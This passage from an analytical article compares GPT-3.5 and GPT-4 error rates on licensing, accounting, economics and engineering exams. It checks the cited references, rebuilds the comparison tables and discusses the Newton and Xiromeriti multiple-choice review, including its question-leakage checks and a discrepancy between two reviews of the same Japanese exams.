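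The range of 20% to 30% fits the entry-level exams in mechanical and civil engineering. Naser and colleagues report that six of GPT-4's 23 wrong answers on the civil engineering exam were close to the correct ones. Counting those as correct would lower the error rate from 29.1% to 21.5%, from near the top of the range to near the bottom. GPT-4's result on the harder structural exam for experienced engineers is outside the range.

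### Looking for the cited works

Some of the references are hard to find under the titles given. A search for three of them found closely related work each time:

| Reference in the review | What the search found |
|---|---|
| A 2023 post by Caplan on EconLog, comparing both versions on his midterm | Two posts on his own blog, Bet On It, one for each version |
| A 2023 CFO Dive article whose title mentions a "striking improvement" | A CFO Dive article on the same accounting study, under a different title |
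| A working paper by Geerling called "The Rise of the Machine" | The article on the college economics test, under a different title |

Authors rename drafts and news sites rewrite headlines, so a different title doesn't prove that the cited item never existed. The exam results are real and public in all three cases. But a reader who follows the reference list may not find the original study, which describes the prompts, tools and versions.

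### The comparison rebuilt

The review's main conclusion holds up when the comparison uses only results in which, as far as the studies allow, both versions worked under the same conditions:

| Field | Study | Questions | GPT-3.5 error rate | GPT-4 error rate | Same questions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Licensing exams pooled by Liu's team | 45 studies | 42% | 19% | Only in 14 studies |
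| Healthcare | Hirosawa's published cases, first diagnosis | 52 | 57.7% | 40.4% | Yes |
| Healthcare | Ríos-Hoyo's hospital cases, first diagnosis | 75 | 80% | 78% | Yes |
| Business | Four professional accounting exams | At least 1,800 | 46.9% | 30.4% | Same question banks |
| Business | Callanan's mock exams for investment analysts, Level I | Not combined with Level II | 41.2% | 26.8% | Yes |
| Economics | Caplan's midterm (points lost) | 8 | 69% | 27% | Yes |
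| Economics | Landsburg's exam on The Big Questions (points lost) | 9 | 100% | 96% | Yes |
| Engineering | Environmental exam by Pursnani and colleagues | 134 | 41% to 53% | 33.6% | Yes |
| Engineering | Frenkel's mechanical exam | 47 | 48.9% | 23.4% | Yes |
| Engineering | Borges's university courses, most common result across eight prompts | 5,579 | 47.8% | 34.2% | Yes |

GPT-4 has the lower error rate in every row, but its lead ranges from 2 to 42 percentage points. That lead varies almost as much within a field as across the whole table. In economics, GPT-4's leads on the two professors' exams were 42 and 4 points.

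The table also can't be used to rank the fields by ChatGPT's ability. GPT-4's error rate is 19% on medical licensing exams and 30.4% on accounting exams, but the two sets of questions may not be equally hard. A version with the same error rate in both fields might still be better at one of them.

### A review limited to multiple choice

Newton and Xiromeriti (2024) used much stricter rules in *ChatGPT performance on multiple choice question examinations in higher education*. They accepted only multiple-choice questions from exams that counted towards a course, a qualification or admission, and only if the original researchers had pasted in each question without extra prompts. This excluded the kind of help that inflated the accounting and engineering figures.

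The search ended on 20 July 2023 and found 53 studies, covering 114 exams and 49,014 questions. On the 18,862 questions that both versions answered, GPT-3.5 got 50.5% wrong and GPT-4 got 24.5% wrong, about half as many. GPT-4 did better on all 36 exams that both versions took, by an average of 25 percentage points. It passed 26 of the 28 exams with an available pass mark, while the older versions passed 13 of 64.

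Most of the evidence is medical, however. Of the 114 exams, 80 were in medicine or related subjects such as pharmacy and dentistry. Both versions took 36 of the exams, and 30 of those were medical. The other six were two sets of programming questions and four exams covering computer science, law, physics and engineering. None of the 36 were in economics, business or accounting, so the 25-point average isn't evidence about those fields.

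One medical study supplied 12,844 of the 18,862 shared questions. Without it, the error rates are about 45% for GPT-3.5 and 23% for GPT-4, and the gap narrows only slightly, from 26 points to 22.

The only engineering comparison is the environmental exam, where Newton and Xiromeriti list an error rate of 57.5% for GPT-3.5. That is higher than in any of the five GPT-3.5 Turbo runs that Pursnani and colleagues reported, and it probably belongs to the older model they called GPT-3.5 Legacy. GPT-4's error rate is 24 points lower than this figure and 7 to 19 points lower than those of the Turbo runs. Newton and Xiromeriti's table also swaps the percentiles for the college economics test, giving microeconomics the 99th and macroeconomics the 91st.

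Newton and Xiromeriti also looked for signs of question leakage. Researchers had taken steps to rule it out for only 28 of the 114 exams, and most of those tested the older versions. GPT-3.5 averaged 56.2% on exams with such a check and 51.4% on the rest, a difference that chance could explain. This is some evidence that leaked questions did not produce GPT-3.5's scores, but they may have affected GPT-4's.

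The review also compared ChatGPT with students. GPT-3.5 beat the average student on 5 of 46 exams and scored about 21 points lower on average. GPT-4 beat the average student on 7 of 20 exams and scored about 5 points lower on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Even the older version's error rate was low enough to worry the researchers. In their example, a student who can answer only 40 of 200 questions uses ChatGPT for the other 160. If it gets 60% of those wrong, it still adds 64 correct answers, raising the student's score from 20% to 52%.

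### The same exam in two reviews

Reviews can also report different error rates for the same study. Kasai's team gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 six years of Japanese medical licensing exams. Newton and Xiromeriti list each exam paper separately, and averaging the results, weighted by number of questions, gives error rates of 45.4% for GPT-3.5 and 21.6% for GPT-4. *Potential of ChatGPT to Pass the Japanese Medical and Healthcare Professional National Licenses*, a review of Japanese exams, gives the same figure for GPT-4 but 58.2% for GPT-3.5.

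GPT-4's lead is therefore 24 points in one review and 37 in the other. One review may have used an older model's score by mistake, since a difference in rounding or weighting would probably have changed the GPT-4 figure too. Three other studies in the Japanese review tested both versions, and GPT-4 led by 29 to 40 points. These leads all exceed the 25-point average in the multiple-choice review, which fits the evidence that GPT-3.5 was especially weak in Japanese.

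Error rates on the computer science exam that Mao and colleagues describe depended heavily on which questions were counted. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each lost at least 40% of the points on the whole exam. Newton and Xiromeriti include only eight multiple-choice questions from the same researchers' test, of which GPT-3.5 got two wrong and GPT-4 none.

Mao and colleagues describe the results subject by subject and do not calculate an average for each field. Their chemistry example again shows the effect of question format. ChatGPT got 56% of the questions with fixed answers wrong, against 31% for the average student, and on the open questions it scored below the weakest student in the class.
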